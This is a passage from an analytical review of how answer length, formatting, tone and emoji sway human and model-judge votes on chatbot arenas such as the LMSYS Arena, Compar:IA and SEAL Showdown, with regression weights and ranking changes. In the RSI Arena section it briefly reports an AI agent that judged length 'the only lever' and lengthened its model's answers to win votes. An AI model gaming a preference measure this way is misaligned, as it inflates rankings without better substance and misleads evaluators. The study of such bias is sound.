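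| Headers | 0.024 | 1.02 to 1 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 1.02 to 1 | 50.5% | 3 |

The weight on length, 0.249, gives odds of e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1. The chance of winning is then 1.28/2.28, or 56.2%. One unit of weight equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Arena points, so 0.249 equals about 43 points.

An answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features would gain about 56 points, and markdown would account for only 13 of them.

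Markdown looks more influential when the regression leaves out length. LMSYS also ran that version, and the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, on bold type from 0.019 to 0.056, and on headers from 0.024 to 0.044. Answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so a regression without a measure of length credits lists with some of the votes that were due to length.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and for an ordinary linear regression there is an exact formula:

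weight on lists without length = weight on lists with length + (weight on length × extra length that comes with lists)

For a logistic regression, the formula gives only a rough estimate. For 0.031 to become 0.111, the last bracket must equal 0.080, and 0.080/0.249 is about 0.32. So an answer with one standard deviation more lists was probably about a third of a standard deviation longer than others with similar headers and bold type. When LMSYS instead controlled for length and ignored markdown, the weight on length rose only from 0.249 to 0.267.

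If a developer turns a paragraph into bullet points and keeps the word count the same, 0.031 is the better guide to the weight on lists. If the developer trains a model to use more lists and its answers get longer as a result, the total advantage is probably closer to 0.111. Either way, LMSYS seems right to call length the dominant factor and the markdown effects second order.

These weights reflect the preferences of a particular crowd. Chiang told Latent Space that coding questions from developers made up 20–30% of what the site received, and Angelopoulos described the voters as enthusiasts and power users. He said the Arena represents "the people that come and vote" and doesn't claim to represent the world. Each weight also averages over very different requests, so it can hide opposite tastes in length between someone who wants a short poem and someone who wants a database explained.

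### Which models rose and fell

LMSYS recalculated the ranking controlling for length, for markdown, and for both. It did the same for the Arena's Hard Prompts category, which includes only more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall, no control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard Prompts, no control | Hard Prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
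| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (August test version) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Five of these models shared sixth place before the correction. Afterwards Claude 3.5 Sonnet was fourth, Llama 3.1 405B was still sixth, Gemini 1.5 Flash was ninth, GPT-4o-mini was eleventh and Grok-2-mini, the smaller version of xAI's Grok-2, was eighteenth. By the regression's estimate, style accounted for a good part of their earlier tie.

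This partly solves the puzzle. GPT-4o-mini did benefit from its presentation, and the Claude models were at a disadvantage. But even in eleventh place, GPT-4o-mini was level with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo and one place behind Claude 3 Opus. That is a strong result for such a cheap model, so its Arena rank was probably not due to style alone.

The Hard Prompts results are also evidence against the idea that easy questions had inflated GPT-4o-mini's rank. The model ranked fourth there, higher than it did overall, and then fell seven places once LMSYS controlled for style. Length and formatting apparently helped an answer at least as much on demanding requests as on ordinary ones. This could be because answers to hard prompts are difficult to check, so voters rely more on how they look, though LMSYS's data can't confirm that.

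Of the models tied for sixth place, the smaller ones all fell overall, while the larger ones held their position or rose. Perhaps a small model can learn the style of a good answer more easily than the knowledge behind it. But this is only a handful of models, and Grok-2, which is not small, fell from second to fifth.

Controlling for markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus by eight places, while controlling for length alone raised it by only two, even though length has by far the largest weight. A model's correction depends on its own style as well as on the weights, so Opus most likely used very little markdown but wasn't especially brief. Lists and headers act as a proxy for length when length isn't measured, so the markdown-only regression would have treated Opus's plain answers as if they were also short. When LMSYS also measured length directly, Opus lost some of that gain and ranked tenth.

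LMSYS wrote in its summary that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Opus and Llama 3.1 405B all "rise substantially". Opus did, but Llama ranked sixth overall both before and after, although it moved ahead of three models it had been tied with and gained a place on hard prompts. Grok-2-mini's 12-place fall may exaggerate the change, since Guanaco-13B fell as many places on AlpacaEval with only a modest loss of points. LMSYS's tables give ranks without scores, so they don't show how many points Grok-2-mini lost.

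ChatGPT-4o-latest, the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT, stayed first under every control, so its lead did not depend on the four features that LMSYS measured.

### Why the weights may not be effects

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. Nobody assigned answers to be long or short, so length may be correlated with something else that voters like. In LMSYS's example, a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question produces a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right. If a voter rewards the model for being right, the regression may attribute part of that vote to length. The weight on length would then be too high, and the correction would over-penalize models that explain their work.

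Angelopoulos gave much the same warning in his interview with Latent Space. He said the new length term takes the predictive power of length out of the models' scores, which removes the bias "under certain conditions, not always verifiable ones". LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, which would have been better evidence.

For a while the Arena offered style control as an optional category and kept the uncorrected ranking as the default. An interviewer for Latent Space had expected the corrected ranking to become the default. Angelopoulos replied that this would introduce the team's opinion about what ought to count, and he wasn't sure why their opinion should be the one used. Some users want to know which model would win at equal length, and others don't care.

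This is a reasonable position, but the uncorrected ranking also involves an opinion, that a vote won by length should count as much as any other. Angelopoulos pointed out that the same method could adjust for a model's price or size. Adjusting for price would presumably have put GPT-4o-mini back near the top, since it cost so little. A user choosing a chatbot for long research reports may need a different adjustment from a user who wants quick facts.

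None of these rankings can show whether OpenAI tuned GPT-4o-mini's style for the Arena.

### Tone and emoji

Style control in 2024 covered only length and markdown, so it did not adjust for votes a model won by being cheerful. By the following spring, models on the Arena had become more emotionally expressive, and the organisers wanted to know whether this helped them win votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added tone and emoji to the style-control regression.

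LMArena used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation as very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative. It told the model to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm answer about a funeral would count as neutral. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or very cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" covered anger, sarcasm and strong dismissiveness. LMArena counted emoji as a separate feature, and also ran a version of the analysis with only the tone labels and the emoji count.

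| Feature | Weight, all features | Weight, tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold type | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The weight on length hardly changed between August 2024, when it was 0.249, and April 2025, when it was 0.238, or about 41 Arena points, even though the set of models had changed and the later regression also included tone. The crowd's preference for length therefore doesn't seem to have been a temporary reaction to the models of summer 2024.

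Positive tones had positive weights, while neutral and negative tones had negative weights. When LMArena stopped controlling for length and markdown, the weight on very positive answers rose by about half, from 0.0285 to 0.0419. Very positive answers therefore probably tended to be longer or more heavily formatted, which explains some but not all of their success.

The weight on emoji was −0.0039, which is close to zero, so among answers with the same tone, length and formatting, extra emoji had almost no association with winning. But emoji can also affect the tone label. LMArena's example of a very positive answer, a reply to a question about an actor's dog, calls the question "delightful" and has emoji throughout. If emoji like these made Gemini more likely to label the tone very positive, the regression would attribute any votes they won to tone. Running the regression without the tone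 labels would help to show whether this happened, but both versions included them.

LMArena also published win rates for each pair of tones. Each figure below is the share of battles that answers with the tone on the left won against answers with the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
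| Negative | 35% | | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 98 Arena points. That is more than twice the advantage of a one-standard-deviation difference in length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of cheerfulness. The figures in this table are raw win rates, which don't adjust for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most enthusiastic, the 64% partly reflects their strength.

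The regression weights suggest a much smaller effect, although LMArena doesn't explain how it scaled the tone labels. If it treated each label as a yes-or-no feature and divided by the standard deviation, and the two answers differed on a given label in a quarter of battles, the standard deviation would be 0.5. Replacing a neutral answer with a very positive one would then add (0.0285 + 0.0258)/0.5 ≈ 0.11, or about 19 Arena points. If the answers differed in only a tenth of battles, it would add about 30 points. On either assumption, most of the 98-point lead comes from something other than tone.

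The same scaling makes the weight on very negative answers hard to interpret. A rare label has a small standard deviation, so its weight can be close to zero even if the tone matters a lot when it occurs.

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. The Arena team thinks this is probably because some users asked for harshness, with prompts such as "Roast me", and voted for the chatbots that complied. In those battles the insult is the substance of the answer, and a polite reply would not have done what the user asked.

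The team also concluded that voters tend to prefer emotional expression, "whether positive or negative", to dry factual answers. The table supports this only for positive emotion. Neutral answers lost to both kinds of positive answer, but they beat negative ones 64% of the time, and negative answers lost to every other tone. The only evidence for a preference for negative emotion is that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and LMArena doesn't report how many battles that figure is based on.

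LMArena's examples also show how hard it is to separate tone from correctness. Its example of a negative tone is a reply to a riddle: Sally has three brothers, and each brother has two sisters, so how many sisters does Sally have? The chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl and then answers seven, but the right answer is one. A voter who rejected this reply may have disliked the scolding or may have noticed the wrong answer, and the vote would be the same either way. Its example of a very negative tone is a reply to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot bluntly but correctly says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

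If chatbots are more often curt when they are wrong, or cheerful when they have a good answer, the tone weights will partly reflect voters' judgment of substance. LMArena acknowledged this possibility and described its results, like those of 2024, as observational.

Controlling for all of these features lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, both of which LMArena described as having strong stylistic and emotional appeal. Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style, rose noticeably. Length had by far the largest weight in that regression, so tone may account for only a small part of these changes.

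## Votes on other platforms and analyses by outside researchers

The team that ran the Arena fitted its regressions to votes from one crowd, which the site's own leaders call enthusiasts and power users. Several other organisations now collect the same kind of votes from different people, and most have fitted similar regressions, so readers can check whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

### The French government's arena

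The most detailed of these studies uses votes from Compar:IA, a public arena that France's Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened in October 2024. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report that visitors vote blind, as on the Arena, and need no account. About 89% of the prompts are in French, and schools and universities use the site widely. The site added a leaderboard in November 2025, whose role they call exploratory and educational.

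Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA, and Farzana and Benavent are at Université Paris Dauphine. Their rankings cover the 116 models with at least 100 battles each. In 11.2% of these battles the visitor kept chatting after voting, so the researchers removed any text that came after the vote. They also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which voters had not seen.

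They then fitted Bradley–Terry models with style terms, first with formatting alone and then with formatting, length and several measures of language together. The table shows, for each feature, how much a model's odds of winning rose when its answer was one standard deviation ahead.

| Feature | Only this feature | All five formatting features | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
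| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

For two otherwise evenly matched models, 19% better odds means winning 54.3% of battles, or a lead of about 30 Arena points. The joint model's 11% equals about 18 points. Every formatting estimate shrank when the regression included the other formatting features, and most shrank again in the joint model. LMSYS found the same pattern on the Arena in 2024, when most of the estimated effect of lists disappeared once the regression included length.

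Bold type has the largest weight of the formatting features here, whereas it had the smallest of the Arena's four weights in 2024. The two regressions measure bold differently, so these numbers don't show that French voters care more about it. LMSYS divides the difference in bold passages by their total, so 12 against 10 counts as 2/22, or 0.09, and two against none counts as 1. Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, which is two in both cases. Each team then divides by the standard deviation in its own data, so one standard deviation more bold corresponds to a different gap between answers in each study. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against comparing the coefficients.

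The modest 8.3% figure for length probably understates its effect. Length had the largest coefficient when Zilinskas and colleagues first added it to the formatting features, but that coefficient shrank substantially once they added the language measures. One of those measures is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer because common words recur. Its coefficient was −26.3%, which probably includes some of the advantage of long answers.

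### Vocabulary variety

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) had the largest positive association in the joint model. MATTR is the share of distinct words in a 50-token window, averaged over all positions as the window slides along the text.

Suppose a 50-word paragraph contains 40 different words. Both ratios are 40/50, or 0.80. If the model repeats the paragraph once, the ordinary ratio drops to 40/100, or 0.40, but MATTR stays at 0.80 because every 50-word window still contains the same 40 words. In the Compar:IA data, MATTR was almost unrelated to length.

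The association persisted when Zilinskas and colleagues removed common function words (+11.7%) and when they removed capitalised words (+13.3%), a rough way of excluding names. It was much stronger among answers of above-median length (+16.5%) than among shorter ones (+4.5%).

It is less clear whether MATTR measures style at all. An answer that names particular laws, drugs or techniques will use a wider range of words than a vague one, and voters may like the specifics rather than the varied wording. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling MATTR vocabulary "richness" for this reason. A developer could not raise MATTR by repeating points in the same words, which is close to what the padded lists in Zheng and colleagues' test did, but could perhaps raise it by training a model to vary its wording.

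Much of the raw pattern came from differences between models. The figure for bold was +29.1% when the regression did not account for which model wrote each answer, and +11.0% when it included model strengths. For MATTR, the figures were +32.3% and +16.8%. Models that won more often also tended to format more, so ability and formatting are as hard to separate here as on the Arena.

### Long conversations and different tasks

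Bold type had a much weaker association with winning in longer conversations. When the regression included only formatting, bold type was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning in battles with one user message and 7.4% higher odds in battles with more. In the joint model, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The figure for MATTR, a measure of vocabulary diversity, changed little, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

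Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold type and headers help readers navigate responses when they have little other information. After several exchanges, voters have also seen how each model handles corrections and remembers what they asked for. This explanation is plausible, but users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or better first answers. The choice of measure could also affect the result, since a count of bold passages accumulates over a conversation and MATTR doesn't. However, length also accumulates, and its association fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%.

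The association with bold was positive in all 14 subject areas, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics, though the smaller groups have wide margins of error. The association with code blocks varied more by task. It was near zero on average, but code blocks were associated with 13.1% better odds on programming requests and 6.1% worse odds on writing requests. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted requests into tasks by keyword and did not validate the sorting, so these figures are only suggestive.

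### Which models moved

Controlling for formatting left the overall order mostly intact, with a correlation of 0.985 between the ratings before and after. But some prominent models moved far in the ranking, and the joint control moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

| Model | Rank, no control | Rank, formatting control | Change with joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2512) | 3 | 24 | −33 |
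| Mistral Small (2603) | 9 | 33 | −35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 56 | −48 |
| GPT-5.3 | 45 | 27 | +43 |
| o4-mini | 76 | 63 | +28 |

The models that fell used heavy formatting, and several of those that rose were more concise. A later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had gained from style control on the Arena in 2024, rose 34 places here under the joint control. These results don't show that Mistral formatted its models' answers to win votes.

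Rankings shifted even more on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, turning the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a reader's existing belief that GPT-5.3 is the better model can't validate the correction, because that belief comes from elsewhere, though it would make the corrected table more convincing to that reader. The corrected table also surprisingly ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fourth and Gemini 3.1 Pro 27th.

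### The test against external benchmarks

If style control removes a bias while preserving differences in ability, the corrected ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this with seven benchmarks, matching exact model versions and requiring at least ten matches. The table gives the rank correlation of each Compar:IA ranking with each benchmark. The last column shows the change in correlation from the raw ranking to the formatting-controlled one, with its 95% interval.

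| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Joint control | Change with formatting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
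| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Formatting control lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, and joint control lowered it with six. But every interval for either control includes zero, so the test doesn't show whether the corrected rankings were better or worse. The seven results are also not independent, because they draw on the same pool of models.

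The test was unlikely to settle the cases of GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved most on the public leaderboard, because the main comparison, the Epoch index, had no matching scores for them. A model can also answer everyday French questions very well without being good at FrontierMath, so a ranking could become a better guide to the substance of those answers without agreeing more closely with these benchmarks.

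Zilinskas and colleagues also compared Compar:IA with four Arena rankings, the raw and style-controlled versions of both the overall and French rankings. Formatting control raised all four correlations by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval included zero. Joint control lowered all four, though only the drop against the raw overall ranking, from 0.792 to 0.710, was statistically clear. Agreement between the two crowds would be weak evidence of accuracy anyway, since they may share tastes.

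They therefore recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which also applies to style controls outside France. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on measured presentation, and publishing both avoids implying that either is the true one. They also want arenas to explain that controlling for length may remove some credit for completeness, and to run experiments that change only the formatting of answers.

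### Comparisons in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes an arena inside an ordinary chat application. Users talk to whichever model they choose, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison between an answer from that model and one from a rival, with both names hidden. Users can decline before they see either answer. They therefore vote during a conversation, whereas people usually go to the Arena to compare models.

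Participants must verify their identity and may hold only one account. Their median age was 31, and 88.6% had at least some college education. People with fewer than 20 battles accounted for 95.3% of the voting, so a small group of frequent voters did not dominate it. English was the language of 64.8% of the prompts. Coding made up 12.4% of prompts, compared with the 20–30% that Chiang reported for the Arena.

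Even in this more casual crowd, longer and more heavily formatted answers did better. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect stronger models writing longer answers.

Scale AI then added differences in token count, markdown and loading time to its Bradley–Terry regression, and a term for which model the user had already been talking to. Controlling for token count alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for markdown alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because o3 often returned plain text. With all three controls, GPT-5 Chat replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place and o3 was back in ninth.

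Users also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI guesses that people take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but slower answers may sometimes have been better. In Scale AI's data, the versions of Claude that "think" before answering beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts but not on easier ones. A single strength score per model can't capture that difference, so the regression might attribute it to loading time. If so, controlling for loading time would penalise models for useful work. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh when only loading time was controlled for.

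Scale AI published these changes in rank but not the coefficients. Its results therefore show the direction of each preference and how it affected the rankings, but not the size of the preference per standard deviation.

### An independent look at 140,000 Arena battles

The Arena also publishes some of its votes, and in February 2026 an outside analyst, Andy Liu, used them to test how well style alone predicts a winner (Liu, 2026). Liu started with a release of 140,000 text battles, of which about 98,000 were usable. The regression used 11 features of each answer, including its word count, formatting, reading level, and scores for flattery and hedging. It included no information about what the answers said or which models wrote them.

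Given one winning and one losing case at random, this regression ranked the winner higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor, followed by bold type and paragraph structure. Bullet points had a slightly negative coefficient. The regression had a McFadden's R² of 0.044, which measures how much better its predicted probabilities fit than those of a baseline without the features. Liu takes this to mean that style leaves about 96% of the variance in preferences unexplained, but the statistic doesn't convert into a share of variance. The low value does show that most of what decides a vote lies outside these 11 features.

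Because stronger models might simply write longer answers, Liu looked separately at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. The style-only figure fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on the models' win rates. The coefficient on word count dropped by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14, which suggests that much of its apparent influence came from differences between models. Paragraphs and bullet points mattered more than word count in these battles.

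Liu concludes from this that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from a regression that predicts the winner correctly less than 60% of the time. The comparison with win rates is also weak evidence, because selecting pairs with similar win rates makes those rates nearly useless for prediction. And two evenly matched models can give answers of very different quality to a particular question, so a short answer may have lost because it left out the solution.

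The flattery score had no detectable association with winning (p = 0.72). This is compatible with LMArena's finding that cheerful answers did well, since an answer can be cheerful without flattering anyone. The score may also have been a poor measure of flattery.

### What people say they want

None of these regressions used what voters say they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's stated values with the scores they gave, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants, born in 75 countries, first rated how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative, helpful and so on. They then each held several conversations, in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models.

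Length had the strongest association with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher, after allowing for the model, the answer's position on the screen and 11 other features. Relevance to the prompt was associated with a gain of 3.69 points, and lists, headings and bold type together with a gain of 1.93. Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers were associated with a loss of 2.14 points, though a refusal concerns substance at least as much as style.

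Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model. Longer answers still did better, by 1.84 points per standard deviation. Differences in model strength can't explain that result, but the longer answers may have been more complete.

People's stated priorities did little to predict which measurable features they rewarded. Chen and colleagues built a text measure for each of the seven priorities, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. Participants who cared more about a quality gave its text measure only 0.09 points more weight on average, which was indistinguishable from zero. This is partly because the measures were crude. When the researchers instead used other participants' impressions of how factual, safe or creative each model was, people favoured models with the qualities they said they valued.

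Participants also saw longer answers as more factual and informative. A voter who sincerely says "I chose the more informative one" may therefore still be responding partly to length.

Comments about length predicted people's preferences better than the survey did. People who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers. The Arena's style control fits a single weight for everyone, so it can't represent these differences.

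### Where the crowds differ

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method close enough to the Arena's that its coefficients can be compared with the Arena's from 2024. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same Nvidia base model, and visitors at a research conference and online voted on the chatbots. The agents then received the votes on their own models and had three more days of training before a second round.

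| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 795 votes | Second round, 1,096 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The length estimates are compatible with the Arena's, but lists mattered more to these voters in both rounds. Bold type gave a clear advantage in the first round and none in the second, which shows how unstable these weights are with around a thousand votes. Using the same formula makes the comparison fairer but not exact, because a standard deviation depends on which models are competing.

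The second round also gave a rare view of how developers, in this case AI agents, respond to votes. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" and changed its model's instructions and training answers to encourage longer replies. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained instead began giving shorter answers, with the median falling from 519 tokens to 305, and stayed level with Nvidia's own version in the style-controlled ranking. The model that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained went from a median of 61 tokens to 508 and gained 172 points on Nvidia's version, even with style controlled, but barely improved on benchmarks. Some of that gain was probably deserved, since answers of 61 tokens must often have left out something useful.

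Expert voters seem to have cared less about length. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions of 12 models. The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But once the regression included formatting and the models' strengths, the coefficient for length was near zero, while bold type and lists remained significant. Ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96. With so few votes, the margin of error on length was wide, so the study could have missed a modest preference.

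In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had researchers compare two plain-text answers to a question about the scientific literature. They told the models to write without formatting and used another language model to clean up any that remained. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length effect of −1.2 percentage points in the SciArena votes, which was not statistically significant.

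Expertise might explain these results, but so might the length of the answers, since extra text probably helps a short answer more than a long one. The typical PRISM answer had 57 words, and length mattered more there than any other feature. The clinicians compared answers of around 4,000 characters, and SciArena's answers are long literature reviews. Compar:IA shows a similar contrast within a single crowd. Among its shorter answers, a one-standard-deviation lead in length went with 44.6% better odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among its longer ones.

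Some crowds may appear to care less about formatting simply because they see fewer pairs of answers in which it differs. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how often traits distinguish the two answers in a pair. Structured formatting scored 0.71 in general arena data but 0.20 in PRISM, and bold or italic type scored 0.60 and 0.02. PRISM's participants therefore had few chances to show a preference for bold type.

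## Experiments comparing the cues that sway people and model judges

To isolate the effect of style, researchers have changed how answers are presented while keeping their content the same as far as possible, then asked judges to choose between the versions. They have mostly used model judges, which are cheap. Few studies have shown the same pairs to people, so for several cues the best available comparison is between an experiment on model judges and ordinary human votes.

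### Padding that adds nothing

In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 almost every time. It fooled GPT-4 in only two of 23 cases, although GPT-4 had written the padding. With so few answers, GPT-4's true error rate could be from about 1% to 28%, but even 28% is far below the rates for the other two. All the judges called a tie whenever they compared identical answers, so GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 were mistaking the reworded list for extra content rather than picking at random between equal answers.

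No people took part in that test. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for analysing evaluations, re-examined the judgments released with MT-Bench and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both human annotators and GPT-4. But those were ordinary answers, and the longer ones may have been better. People who like detail might still notice when a list repeats itself.

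*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tested cruder padding on a later judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers repeated each of the model's own AlpacaEval answers so that the text appeared three times, then had the model judge the tripled answers against the ordinary ones. The tripled answers won less than half the time, so the judge was not simply choosing the longer answer.

### Length that adds information

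The same paper offers an explanation for why some long answers win and others don't. It treats an answer's quality as the sum of two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whatever makes an answer acceptable regardless of length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, which is higher when the text is less predictable from the question. Copying an answer three times adds no information mass and makes the answer less desirable, so the copied version should lose to the original.

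To test the first part, they prompted GPT-4 Turbo for answers that were biased, contradictory, illogical, rambling or offensive, while keeping the entropy about the same. These answers all lost heavily to ordinary ones, while answers prompted to be logical or relevant did better. To test the second, they asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for any change in desirability. Detailed answers had more entropy and won more often, while concise ones had less and won less often.

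This is a useful way to think about length, but entropy doesn't distinguish a helpful fact from a false or trivial one. Desirability has a problem too, because the paper defines it as the chance that the judge will accept the answer, which is close to what it is supposed to explain. The experiments show that length isn't enough to win without acceptable content, but not that every extra piece of information a judge rewards is worth reading.

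Adding length also stopped helping at some point. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five length ranges and compared these answers with its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words. Answers averaging 146 words won 20.7% of the time. The win rate rose to 47.3% at 355 words, 62.6% at 541 and 71.2% at 708, then fell to 67.0% at 913. The researchers suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

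The study's human evaluation is its most useful part for comparing judges. Twenty-five people in the technology industry with expertise in language models compared the same concise and detailed answers with the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, without knowing which was which.

| Model writing the answers | People's win rate, concise to detailed | GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% to 61.6% | 16.0% to 65.8% |
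| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% to 46.1% | 11.1% to 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 9.2% to 45.5% | 13.2% to 42.7% |

People's verdicts moved at least as much as the model judge's. GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers gained 51 percentage points over its concise ones with people, and 50 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. This counts against the idea that only model judges favor long answers, at least where the extra length carries information. When the researchers used baseline answers of matching length, the change in people's verdicts on these answers shrank to about 26 points, so roughly half of the original difference depended on one answer being longer than the other.

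Professional expertise doesn't seem to remove this preference. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers and was told to make them excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including precision and completeness. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time.

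But the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. The researchers estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. If that share applies to all the comparisons, length accounted for 11 of the 17 percentage points above 50%, and the lawyers would have picked the intended better answer only about 56% of the time if both answers had been the same length.

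Yang and colleagues warn against calling all of this bias, because good legal work often needs extra length to cover exceptions and edge cases. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Still, the result makes expertise a less convincing explanation for why length had almost no effect among the clinicians on MedArena.

People may favour longer answers partly because they don't read everything. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators said in interviews that they sometimes skimmed especially long answers and used rules of thumb to decide which was better. A reader who skims can more easily tell that an answer covers many points than check whether those points are right.

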